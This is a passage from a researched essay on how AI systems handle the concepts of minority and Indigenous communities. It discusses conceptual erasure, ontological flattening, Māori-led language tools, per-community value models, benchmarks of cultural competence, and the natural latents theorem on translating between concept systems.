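The premise about training data is the safest. Mollema supports the premise about defaults partly with work by Atari and colleagues, who found that GPT's answers to psychological tests most resembled those of people in rich Western democracies. He also ran a small test with concepts of the Akan people of Ghana, such as okra, which gives life to the body, and ntoro, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" None of the answers mentioned an Akan concept.

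Mollema accepts that a chatbot can define ntoro if asked, but argues that it won't use the concept unprompted. If a model holds a mixture of meanings, this test measures how it weights them by default, because nothing in the questions suggested that an Akan person was asking. The result is little evidence of how the model would answer someone who wrote in an Akan language about a family in Ghana. It also rests on four questions put to one chatbot more than a year ago. *Insidious by Design* (2026) reports that models portrayed African characters' communal ties in individualist terms, a related problem that arose even though the subject was plainly African.

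The prediction that people will give up their concepts has the least support. Mollema has no measurements of people's concepts before and after they began using AI. Researchers could test the prediction by following Ghanaian pupils with and without AI tutors for several years and comparing how they use words such as ntoro. They would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of schools, churches, television and migration.

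Another of Mollema's examples fits the argument badly. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was. This may well be erasure, but Ai Weiwei is famous, so the most likely cause is censorship. A developer can lift a ban on a topic much more easily than it can change which concepts a model uses by default.

Mollema considers the objection that dominant and marginalised groups share many concepts. Drivers everywhere refuel when the gauge points to "E", and people everywhere take an umbrella when it looks like rain. He replies that models reinforce these concepts because they are common, and that communities stand to lose the rare ones. This reply has merit, but it also means that only some concepts would be erased, and that the seriousness of the loss depends on which ones.

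Losing even one concept could matter a great deal because some ideas work like hinges, a point Mollema takes from Wittgenstein. These ideas have to stay fixed before people can question or doubt anything else. Whakapapa seems to work this way for Māori, since kaitiakitanga depends on it.

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) treats social and historical context as essential to defining erasure, because erasure depends on who is harmed and which social arrangements it helps to preserve. Counting words in a model's answers is therefore not enough to establish erasure. A chatbot's never mentioning ntoro could be a harmless default in one setting and part of a long suppression in another.

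### Ontological flattening

Rashid Mushkani, a researcher in Montreal, is more concerned with who controls the categories. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) defines "ontological flattening" as turning local, disputed or historically specific meanings into a narrow technical category, measure, rule or target, which people then treat as neutral and find hard to contest.

Mushkani requires four conditions. The original concept must depend on context, be disputed or have a particular history. An AI system must fix it in some restricted form. In the process, disagreement, uncertainty or context must disappear, be treated as noise, or end up where later users can't access it. And the people affected must have no real way to contest or revise the result, before or after the system is deployed.

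This differs from ordinary bias. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled images that researchers used to train image-recognition systems. Schmer-Galunder describes how the scholar Kate Crawford found that it had 2,833 subcategories of "person" and that it labelled a photograph of a young man drinking beer "alcoholic, boozer". Someone checking for bias might decide the label was wrong for this man and choose another. Mushkani would also ask whether anyone had the authority to sort photographs of strangers into such categories.

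Mushkani accepts that all AI systems have to simplify. Simplification is legitimate if the developers limit what the system is for, document their reasons, keep a record of dissent and of the alternatives they know about, and give affected people a right to revise or appeal. They must also not present the output as a complete description of social life.

Flattening requires all four conditions, so a category that people have a real right to revise does not count as flattening, however poor the category is. If the housing office kept its definition of a household but opened an effective appeals process, it would no longer be flattening, but its records would still be wrong until somebody won an appeal. The concept of flattening therefore fits the complaint about having no say better than the complaint about accuracy.

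### Public spaces in Montreal

Mushkani's most detailed example is a project he helped to run, described in *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The team worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal to train an image generator to draw more inclusive streets, parks and squares.

In six workshops, 28 participants described their reactions to pairs of photographs of public spaces, producing 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Merging similar ones left 35. Participants then ranked and refined these into six criteria, each covering more than a hundred of the original concepts on average: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

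Next, 18 people compared pairs of computer-generated images. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and moved a slider towards the image that did better on each, with the middle meaning neutral. The final dataset had 37,710 comparisons, 35,510 for training and 2,200 for testing.

The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, needs one winner from each pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across the three criteria in each comparison, not across residents. If a resident thought the left image was safer and more comfortable but the right one more inclusive, the label was "left", just as it would have been if the left image had won on all three. The vote reduced eight possible patterns of left-or-right judgments to two labels, so the model received the same label for results that a resident regarded as different.

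Neutral ratings, which the training did not use, made the loss larger. They were especially common for inclusivity, which participants found more subjective. When inclusivity got a neutral rating, the winner depended on the other criteria, so inclusivity probably influenced the model less than comfort did.

In the test, people preferred the new model's image in about 700 comparisons and the original model's in about 300, so the training had helped. But they were neutral in about 1,100, or roughly half. The new model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but it did not reliably draw ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. Multilingual signs were among the participants' original concepts and part of their definition of inclusivity. The voting may have eliminated them, although image generators of that period also had trouble drawing any text.

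This example shows well how much information a training method can discard, but it is weaker evidence that a majority flattened a minority's concepts. The participants did much of the merging themselves and considered the six criteria comprehensive enough. The researchers also kept the neutral ratings in the data. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that covers the same project, treats those ratings as possible signs of ambiguity or of conflict between values. Mushkani still sees a risk of compression in the project and says the participants' long-term authority over it is only partly known.

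The project also took place in a single city with few participants, and its workshops were not meant to compare different communities' concept systems. Someone who uses a wheelchair and someone who doesn't may share a concept of accessibility but care about it to different degrees, which would be a difference in preferences. Mushkani's two other cases, also about city streets, come from the same line of work. In one, 12 people rated 60 locations for inclusivity, and researchers applied a model trained on their ratings to about 45,000 street images. The participants had connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, but the model could start to rate places by how attractive they looked in a photograph. Mushkani chose the cases partly because they suited the theme, and offers them as illustrations of how flattening happens, not as proof of how common it is.

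### A right to revise the categories

Mushkani's remedy is to give affected people "procedural standing", the power to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system, including decisions about its categories. Many projects let people speak without giving them this power. A consultation lets participants state their views, and co-design gives them some influence over categories. A right of appeal obliges a named person to answer their objections, and a veto lets them stop a release. Mushkani treats these as different levels of authority because developers can listen to everyone without changing anything.

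The Montreal participants took part in co-design, but with stronger rights they might have refused to let one vote combine safety with inclusivity. The developers could then have had the model predict each criterion separately, as Mushkani suggests, or reported neutral ratings as a separate result.

Mushkani acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that such rights improve the results. A small community that has to review every new model could also end up doing a great deal of unpaid work for AI companies, so Mushkani would require developers to pay participants, translate materials and limit what they ask people to review.

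Standing doesn't guarantee a good outcome, either, as Chang's experience with ren shows. If several communities share one category, a revision that suits one may make it less useful to another. If Māori redefined "guardianship" for everyone, lawyers who deal with orphaned children would need a new word. Developers who granted revision rights to many communities would probably have to keep several versions of some concepts, and would then no longer have a single set of concepts.

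### All description simplifies

A defender of shared concepts may reply that every description leaves things out, so if leaving things out wrongs the people described, every description of people wrongs them. The community's own concept of a household also leaves out a good deal, such as who pays the rent.

This would answer a critic who demanded complete descriptions, but the complaint about accuracy covers only omissions that matter to the community. How much they matter depends on what people do with the description. Schmer-Galunder illustrates this with an example from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to describe forests by the timber they would yield. They then planted trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, but the soil slowly degraded, and disease and storms did more damage. The full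 harm took generations to appear.

The foresters did harm when they rebuilt the forest to suit their timber figures, even though the figures may have been accurate. An AI that pursues "guardianship" on an island could similarly reshape a community's practices to fit that concept. By the same reasoning, a simplification with a narrow use, such as a bus timetable that ignores whakapapa, may do no harm.

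### Communities change and borrow

Communities also adopt new concepts willingly, and not every change is a loss. In his essay with Kane Milne, Hirini Kaa describes how Māori eagerly adopted reading and writing and used them to carry traditional oratory far beyond the marae, the community meeting ground. Christian texts changed Māori thinking too. Kaa quotes the scholar Michael Stevens on the danger of "simply equating cultural change with cultural loss", and argues that Māori ancestors chose which ideas to adopt. Milne adds that the guitar had a large effect on Māori culture, but that Māori treated it according to their own worldview.

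Māori took up a powerful technology that arrived with foreign ideas and used it to strengthen some of their own traditions. This history counts against Mollema's prediction, because people may do the same with language models.

But Kaa also says that literacy was "weaponised against us". It was central to an education system that tried to replace Māori knowledge with the colonisers' knowledge. Reading helped or harmed Māori thought depending on who controlled its use. Milne sees control as the problem with AI too, and takes a recent US government directive to Anthropic as a sign that Māori control neither the tools nor the knowledge that AI companies store.

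People borrow a concept freely only if they could have declined it and can still find the one it replaces. A model's default concepts make this harder because they come with the tool and users may not notice them. This supports the complaint that communities have no say, even if Mollema is wrong about how much they will lose.

### Concepts that oppress a community's own members

Some concepts wrong the people they apply to. Falbo cites an example from the philosopher Katharine Jenkins. In England before 1991, being a wife meant that a woman did not have full legal control over who had sexual access to her body. If a minority community has a similar concept of a wife, an AI that served the community in its own terms would help to oppress some of its members. A woman there might need the outside concept of marital rape as badly as Carmita Wood needed the concept of sexual harassment.

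This objection is right about what communities may demand, and Mushkani agrees that some concepts should be excluded because they deny other people equal standing. For instance, a model of public space should not adopt an idea of safety in which the mere presence of marginalised people counts as a danger. Mushkani wants anyone who excludes a concept to say publicly what they excluded and why, record who decided, and offer a way to appeal. Otherwise a majority could call any unfamiliar concept oppressive and delete it.

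The objection supports a single concept system less than it may seem to. The English concept of a wife and the concepts that failed Wood were the majority's own. Falbo also argues that having the right concept is sometimes not enough, because other concepts can keep people from applying it. People have long had the concept of a rapist, but many find it hard to apply to a popular, successful young man, such as the Stanford student athlete in Falbo's example, who assaulted an unconscious woman. Replacing a minority's concepts with the majority's could bring in such distortions along with the protections.

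A better answer is to give individual members, including dissenters, the right to revise the concepts, and not only the leaders who speak for the community. In the dispute over bulubulu, Fijian women's advocates needed the vocabulary of human rights to describe one wrong and the local concept to say what was worth keeping, so an AI with only one of the two would have served them badly.

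## The case for a separate value model for each community

A per-community value model represents what one community values, using that community's own concepts. It can be a whole model or a separable part of one. An AI helping to manage Moutohorā would consult a model of Ngāti Awa's values, and a housing office's AI would use each community's own idea of a household.

A separate model is most attractive when a decision concerns one community alone. If Ngāti Awa are deciding how to teach young people to harvest petrels, other people's idea of a harvest is irrelevant, except perhaps to fill gaps in the evidence. Even so, a separate model is more accurate than a mixture of meanings only if the mixture has learned the community's concepts badly or selects the wrong ones.

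Shared training can easily make a model worse for a small group. Developers usually train a model to do well on average, and a small group hardly affects the average. Suppose a new version's error rate is one percentage point lower for 95 per cent of users and ten points higher for the other 5 per cent. The average error rate still falls by 0.45 points, so the new version looks better.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that Te Hiku Media, a tribal broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had with its own software. The team had trained a new version of a model that transcribes spoken Māori, and its overall error rate had fallen. But native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so whakarongo, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly,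 but the new one sometimes turned whakamua, "forward", into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

The team suspected that the 930 hours of English recordings they had added caused the problem, because the "h" sound in English is almost always spelled with the letter h. They delayed the release until they had added about 90 hours of speech with more regional variation and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between the two languages. This fixed the problem without a separate model for northerners, and the problem concerned pronunciation, not concepts. But the fix depended on specialists who knew the dialect and could stop a release, whereas a company abroad might have seen only the lower error rate.

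Some supporters of separate models care more about who controls them than about how accurate they are. Commercial models now write fluent Māori. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, treats this partly as a loss because Māori have no authority over those models. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) describes a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, whose members hold that data should be subject to the laws of the Indigenous nation it came from, whatever country stores it. At a workshop in Botswana in 2018, they drew up the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. By these principles, a company would be wrong to model a tribe's values without permission, even if the model were perfectly accurate, and the tribe might reasonably prefer a less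 accurate model of its own.

### From a written profile to a separate model

The simplest design is a written profile of the community, which the developer puts in the prompt. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) describes the model's task as choosing the option o that maximises f(p, q, o), where p is the profile, q is the question and f is the model's estimate of how well the option suits the community. A profile takes little effort to write, and members can read and correct it. But f is the same for every community, so the model interprets each profile with the concepts it already has. If it has learned "mauri" as a word for water quality, an instruction to protect a lake's mauri will achieve little unless the profile also explains the term.

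Steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Developers can add another list, v, to an activation h to get h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. They might find v by taking the model's average activations on the community's text and subtracting its average activations on other text. This can shift the emphasis of the model's answers, but it is unlikely to teach the model a concept it lacks.

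One large model can serve many communities because developers can add a small module for each. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they leave a large table of the model's numbers, W, unchanged and train two small tables, A and B. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together might contain about 65,500.

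Full fine-tuning changes W itself by training on a community's data. The result still depends heavily on the starting model. The Waikato researchers adapted a translation model originally trained only on English text. It could not write the marks that show long vowels in Māori, so tāngata, "people", came out as "tngata". They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and asked it in Māori who the Māori people of Waikato were. It gave a circular answer, saying that they were the Māori people of Waikato, known as Waikato Māori.

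Those models are old, and current ones write Māori far better. A more lasting problem is that the researchers trained Llama 2 partly on English questions and answers they had put through Google Translate. Even if the training had worked perfectly, much of what the model learned would have been English concepts in Māori words.

The most separate design is a model that the community builds and owns. Members choose the data, decide who may use the model and, ideally, run it on their own computers.

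### Te Hiku Media's language tools

Te Hiku Media comes close to having a separate value model for its community. It belongs to five iwi, or tribes, of the far north, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). According to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku's staff met the community's elders in 2013 to discuss putting its recordings online. They built their own platform because the global ones required them to sign over some of their rights. The archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. Later, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read phrases aloud, which produced over 300 hours of labelled speech for training.

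The resulting model transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and mixed Māori-English speech with 82 per cent. Te Hiku has also made tools that give feedback on pronunciation and read text aloud. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, and a "kaitiakitanga licence" forbids using the tools for purposes such as discrimination.

These tools recognise and produce speech, but they are not value models and could not rank two futures for an island. People apply the tribes' values when they decide what to record, who may use it and whether a new version is good enough to release. Te Hiku is therefore good evidence that a community can own and govern an AI system, but not that anyone can build a good model of a community's values.

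Its independence also has limits. It trained its models on eight Nvidia processors with Nvidia's free software, and a government fund agreed to support its main project for seven years from 2020. Sapignoli and Hudson say that Indigenous AI projects in general rely on the existing industry even as they try to change it.

Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, hopes to build language models that tribes own. He and his student Kingsley Eng have started with a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, which they describe in Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. A language model could express judgements as well as sounds, so a tribe that owned one would have something much closer to a value model.

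### How well models predict a community's preferences

CommunityBench is a large test of the written profile, the design that needs the fewest resources. Lin and Wei took 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit forums. A typical item has a post and about four replies that members had voted on. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each forum from its 50 most popular posts, among other material. Lin and Wei then tested 17 models on four tasks: picking the reply the forum preferred, predicting how its support was divided among the replies, writing a reply in the forum's style, and identifying the forum from the votes.

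The best model on the first task, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred reply 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Predicting the division of support was harder. The best model scored 0.17 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in the order of the replies and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o identified the right forum 84 per cent of the time but did nearly as well without seeing the votes, so it was probably recognising the topic. Accuracy was also lower for forums with fewer subscribers.

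These scores may understate the models' ability. A forum's support was typically spread about as widely as if three replies were equally popular, so there was often no clear favourite. Reddit also publishes only the difference between votes for and against a reply. A score of 5 might mean 10 votes to 5 or 100 to 95, and Lin and Wei had to estimate which. Early or funny replies tend to collect votes, so even a long-standing member of the forum might have done badly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

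The test also measures preferences in online forums, not concepts in cultures. Members of two film forums may vote for different replies while meaning the same thing by "film". A model's score therefore wouldn't show whether it understood mauri or could learn to. The result for small forums is still a warning, because it suggests that a written profile doesn't fully make up for how little a model has learned about a small community.

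Lin and Wei found that models performed better with a summary of a forum than with its basic description, and better still with its conversations. A community that wants an AI to understand it may therefore do better to supply examples of its members talking than a statement of its values.

### Where one community ends

Anyone who builds a model for each community must first decide what the communities are. Researchers often use countries, partly because this makes large surveys easier. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examined 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36 per cent used nationality to mark the boundaries of cultures.

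*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 benchmarks, or standard tests, of how language models handle culture, and faults six for treating countries as cultures. One of the six, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Anthropologists object that states are political creations, shaped by colonisation and migration, and that people within them differ in ethnicity, language and religion. In New Zealand, about 18 per cent of people described themselves as Māori in the 2023 census. A separate value model for New Zealand would therefore consist mostly of non-Māori people's concepts, and Māori would gain very little from it.

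A single Māori model could repeat the problem on a smaller scale. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who has written a book on Indigenous AI governance, complains that large technology companies reduce the dialects of different tribes to one standard Māori. To avoid this, Keegan plans separate models for tribes such as Maniapoto and Tūhoe, and no general Māori one. Both are talking mainly about dialect, but McAllister and colleagues found that Māori also disagree among themselves about concepts, including whether a kaitiaki can be human.

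One reply is that nobody needs a complete map of the world's communities. Zhou and colleagues recommend "localization", the software industry's practice of adapting a product to a stated task and audience. They suggest that the most useful way to divide a healthcare chatbot's users may be by medical knowledge rather than nationality. For the petrels of Moutohorā, the relevant community would be the people with customary authority over the island. This approach works well unless two groups both claim that authority.

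Someone must also speak for the community. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise most of the benchmarks for using a few annotators, the people who label the data, to represent a whole culture. A community with its own institutions can choose its representatives. Te Hiku Media answers to its five tribes, and Keegan is asking the three tribes of the woman who recorded his synthetic voice to become the voice's guardians.

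Many communities have no such institutions. Sapignoli and Hudson, following the anthropologist Elizabeth Povinelli, warn that governments tend to recognise Indigenous difference only when people can present it as a bounded "culture" that fits existing arrangements. A company that offered a value model to each recognised community could push people to present themselves in the same way. It might also leave out scattered groups, such as domestic workers from many countries who have developed their own ideas of what an employer owes them.

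### People who belong to several communities

Ngaringi Katipa, the woman behind Keegan's voice, belongs to three tribes. She is also a translator and a teacher, and might use different concepts in each role. An AI that assigned her to one community would leave out part of what she values.

Lin and Wei suggest treating each person as a combination of communities. They trained a small model on what many communities preferred and used it to predict individuals' answers to social surveys. The small model did better than a model that had only the person's demographic details in its prompt. Different memberships mattered for different subjects, with religion useful for predicting views on citizenship and social status for predicting views on the role of government. Predictions were best when they took all of a person's memberships into account.

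This is a promising way to predict answers, but it brings back averaging within each person. Imagine a nurse whose religious community sees a dying patient's last days as a time of preparation, while the nurse's profession sees them as a time to relieve symptoms. A weighted mixture might predict fairly well what the nurse will do, but it would not settle which concept should guide an AI that assists at the bedside. The nurse may want to keep both and decide case by case.

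The AI could ask people which model to use instead of guessing from their background. This reduces the risk of stereotyping, although other members of the community may dispute the choice. Zhou and colleagues recount an exchange between two Latina high school students in which one speaks Spanish and the other tells her not to bother because her Spanish isn't good enough. Both girls treated Spanish as a sign of being properly Mexican, but they were arguing about who qualified, so a model with a fixed list of members would have favored one girl's position over the other's.

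### Models of a changing community

A value model records a community as it was when someone collected the data. A model trained on Ngāti Awa's decisions during their ban on taking petrels might have treated the ban as a permanent value, when it was a response to falling petrel numbers.

Text about a community is particularly likely to be out of date. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports. That image came from the city's history of immigrant factory workers, but many residents now work in healthcare and universities. Zhou and colleagues argue that when researchers collect statements of the form "in this group, people believe that", they learn mainly what the writers think of the group and miss whatever is too ordinary to remark on.

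Supporters of separate models can reply that a single concept system also goes out of date, and that a small community would find it harder to get that system changed. A community that owns its model can retrain it, and one with only a written profile can edit that in an afternoon. Either way, the community needs people with time to do the work.

Data can also be chosen deliberately to favour the past. Te Hiku wants its speech technology to help restore the language by giving learners examples of native speech to aim for. That makes sense for pronunciation, but recordings of people born in the nineteenth century also contain nineteenth-century opinions. A model that learned values from them could give those opinions an authority that living members of the community would dispute.

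### Dissenters within a community

Separate models remove only some of the averaging. If people's positions can be put on one scale, the total variance equals the variance between communities plus the average variance within them. A model that represents each community by its average captures the differences between communities but ignores those among their members. How much members differ depends on the concept and the community.

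Common ways of building a community's value model tend to favour the majority within that community. The CommunityBench profiles drew on each forum's most popular posts, so unpopular views were unlikely to be included. AlKhamissi and colleagues found six benchmarks that treated majority judgments as correct answers. One of them, Social Chemistry 101, collected explanations that showed people reasoning in different ways, but still used the most common answers for training. A dissenter could be worse off with a model of their own community than with one from outside it, because leaders could present the community's model as its own voice.

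Developers could keep dividing communities until each person had their own model, but Lin and Wei point out that most individuals provide too little data and that this would be expensive. A more practical answer is to include members' disagreements in the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording where members disagree and why, accepting more than one answer as correct, and letting the community identify which disputes matter. Members would also need their own rights to revise the model.

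Letting members leave helps only in some cases. A woman who dislikes her community's model can use another chatbot. But if the community's council uses that model to decide who inherits a house, she can't avoid it without giving up her claim.

### Small communities and scarce data

Communities with unusual concepts and few texts have the most to gain from their own model, but they are also the hardest to build one for. The Waikato researchers found that the Māori part of a large public collection of web text was of poor quality, and that much of it was not in Māori. Training a large model from scratch would also have cost far more than they could afford. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 processors, which at $25,000 to $30,000 each would have cost $400 million to $480 million.

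Keegan and Eng's synthetic voice is a more encouraging example. They needed only 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Te Hiku's main project, Papa Reo, is meant to help smaller Indigenous communities make their own speech tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

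Speech is probably much easier to model than values, though. A language has a few dozen sounds, and a speaker uses most of them within minutes. A concept such as tapu applies to burial grounds, food and heirlooms, and some of the situations that reveal its limits may come up only once in a generation. A few hours of recordings would miss most of those situations.

A small community could add a module to a large shared model, which requires much less data than training a model from scratch. The resulting model would be less separate, since the module's meaning depends on concepts that the large model learned from everyone else. Small communities have an advantage in that developers can ask them directly. If its members are willing to give up their evenings, a tribe of 2,000 people can meet to discuss hard cases and correct a model's answers, which a nation of 50 million cannot do.

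### Decisions that affect several communities

Few important decisions concern only one community. A dam affects everyone along the river, and even a petrel harvest on Moutohorā matters to other New Zealanders who care about the birds. Separate value models don't determine what to do in these cases, and their outputs may be hard to compare. If one model scores futures by the river's mauri and another by megawatts, an AI can't add the scores together without deciding how to weigh mauri against megawatts.

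The communities may still be able to compare plans. Suppose they are considering three ways to run the dam. Each community's model can predict each plan's results in that community's own terms and rank all three plans, so the communities don't have to agree on one description of the results. They could then vote, bargain or give each community a veto over the plans it finds intolerable.

This requires only that everyone understands the plans, such as "keep the gates open from May to August". But if engineers draw up all three, none may include the ceremony that one tribe considers essential before anyone alters the river, and the tribe's model would then only be able to rank three plans that the tribe would reject. The tribe needs to be able to add its own plan, written so that the engineers can understand it and carry it out.

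## The case for keeping local concepts and translating between them

People who want to keep local concepts propose that a single AI system hold many communities' concepts side by side, without merging them by vote or by averaging. Translation is central to this proposal because, for example, a tribe's own plan for a dam is useful only if the engineers understand it as the tribe does. The communities would use a small core of common terms with one another, and the system would mark whatever those terms leave out.

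For the dam, the core might consist of dates, water levels, megawatts, trout numbers and the names of the people with authority over each stretch of river. Mauri would have a separate entry, in the tribe's own words, with examples of how members apply it. The entry would also include the nearest core term, "water quality", an explanation of how that term falls short, and the names of people who can settle doubtful cases. An engineer who asked about a plan would see its effects on power output and trout numbers, with a warning that the plan also affects mauri in ways the water-quality figures don't cover.

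*Constituting What Counts* makes a similar proposal for humans and AI systems. It argues that people should build a meeting point between the human and AI pictures of the world, and worry less about whether the AI has learned the right ontology.

The proposal depends on how well local concepts translate into the core. The separate entries would be unnecessary if every concept translated perfectly, and the core would be useless if none translated at all. It therefore works only if most differences between communities are small or easy to explain, and if there is some way to find the others.

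### Marking the gaps

Dictionaries of family terms show what such marks could look like. Mandarin has a word, shūshu, for a father's younger brother, while English has only "uncle". A dictionary that pairs the two words looks correct, but someone translating "my uncle is here" into Mandarin has to guess which kind of uncle it is. Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) developed a partly automatic method, starting with kinship, for recording words that are specific to one language and "lexical gaps", where a language has no word for an idea. A system could use this information to detect when it needs to ask which uncle is meant.

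People can have a concept without having a word for it. English has no single word for a father's younger brother, for example, but English speakers can easily think about one. *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, an essay on how minds divide up the world, argues that foreign words without an English equivalent still name concepts of a familiar type that English speakers happen not to have named.

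Differences in meaning are harder to notice when a translation seems to work. The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro studied Amazonian peoples who hold that jaguars see themselves as people and see blood as manioc beer. A listener who hears that jaguars drink manioc beer may know every word but wrongly imagine a brew made from manioc, when the speaker means what humans see as blood. Viveiros de Castro recommends "controlled equivocation", in which translators assume that matching words may differ in meaning and keep the difference in view. Under this approach, an anthropologist who is told that peccaries (pig-like animals) are human should ask what this reveals about the speaker's ideas of humans and peccaries.

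Turska (2025), in *Not agreement but understanding*, uses this work to distinguish a lack of information from a difference in interpretation. Someone who buys a car can find out how reliable it is by driving it for a few years. But two scientists who disagree about whether plants are conscious may accept the same experimental results but mean different things by "conscious", so further experiments may not settle the disagreement. Similarly, more water samples will not correct an AI that thinks of mauri as water quality.

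Turska thinks Davidson was right that people can explain such differences, but wrong to make it sound easy, since few people spell out their basic categories in everyday conversation. She also rejects Viveiros de Castro's talk of separate worlds, which makes it hard to see how he could have explained the jaguars to anyone. She thinks the differences arise from people's experiences and activities, and that people can come to understand one another without agreeing. If so, a mark against a concept should show users that they have more to learn about it, without discouraging them from trying.

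### Meta-cultural competence

No developer could list every community's concepts, and nobody can mark a gap until someone has found it. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) therefore argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that an AI's knowledge of particular cultures matters less than its ability to deal with an unfamiliar one. They count even the dog lovers of Albuquerque as a culture, and if groups that small count, almost everyone belongs to at least one that AI systems have little information about.

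They illustrate the idea by extending a well-known thought experiment about an octopus. Two pairs of friends, split between two islands, chat over an undersea telegraph cable. The octopus listens in, learns how each pair talks, then cuts the cable and impersonates the people on the far island. Later a new castaway arrives and asks to speak to a friend on that island.

The octopus could deny that the friend exists, which shuts them out. It could reply in the style it learned from the others, which would make the friend seem confused. It could also go back to listening at fixed intervals, but newcomers don't arrive on schedule. Saha and colleagues prefer an octopus that notices when a conversation doesn't fit what it has learned, keeps the conversation going while it listens again, and learns the new pattern from a few messages.

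Unlike the octopus, an AI doesn't have to hide its ignorance, and Saha and colleagues want AI systems to be open about what they don't know. They divide meta-cultural competence into two abilities. "Variational awareness" means knowing roughly how much practices vary, even without knowing who does what. "Explication and negotiation" means telling users what the system understands and where it may be wrong, then learning what it needs from them with as few questions as possible.

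They measure variational awareness with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a model gives each possible answer d a probability p(d), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d).

People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries and on the left in the rest. If a model is asked which side people drive on, with no country named, its answers should therefore have an entropy of about 0.92 bits. If the question names Kenya, the entropy should fall to nearly zero, because people there drive on the left.

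Saha and colleagues tested how naming a country affected Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, using 25 questions about everyday life in five countries. The model became more certain in only 48 per cent of the questions for India and the United States, 40 per cent for China and Kenya, and 24 per cent for Iran. It captured very little of the variation in food, colours and units of measurement.

The test is meant as a demonstration, and its results are hard to interpret. A model that has little information about Iran should give less certain answers when a question mentions Iran, so a rise in entropy may reflect that lack of information. Newer models may also do much better.

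The test is also limited to a fixed list of answers. A list works for which side of the road to drive on, because Kenyans and Americans drive on different sides but have the same concepts of left and right. But if the listed answers for how people relate to a forest were "ownership" and "guardianship", a model could be as uncertain as possible between them and still give no weight to descent from a common ancestor. Explication and negotiation are more useful in such cases because they let users supply an answer that the developers left out.

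### Natural latents

Asking users questions can help only if the system can connect their answers to something in its own model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such a connection must exist. They suggest it could apply to humans and AI systems, or to people from different cultures.

Suppose two observers, Ana and Ben, both study the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of gas in one container. They agree on the probability of everything they might observe there, but they may explain it with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B.

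A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common. For someone who already knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent variable is *redundant* if an observer can work it out from either part alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is their main example. In a gas at equilibrium, a thermometer gives nearly the same reading in either region, so temperature is redundant. Once Ana knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about the molecules in one region from the exact movements of those in the other, so temperature also mediates.

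Now suppose Ana and Ben make the same predictions, and each uses a latent variable that mediates. By the theorem, Ana can be certain that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever mediating variable Ben uses, if and only if Λ_A is also redundant.

Redundancy is enough to make Λ_A a function of Ben's variable, Λ_B. Because Λ_B mediates between X₁ and X₂, they are independent once its value is fixed, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both of these equal Λ_A, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. Each value of Λ_B therefore fixes a single value of Λ_A.

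Redundancy is necessary because Ana's guarantee covers every latent variable Ben could choose, including X₁ itself. X₁ would be a clumsy choice, but it mediates, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Λ_A must therefore be a function of X₁. Ben could also have chosen X₂, so Λ_A must be a function of X₂ too, which means Ana can work out her variable from either part alone.

If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, and Ana and Ben can translate in both directions without loss.

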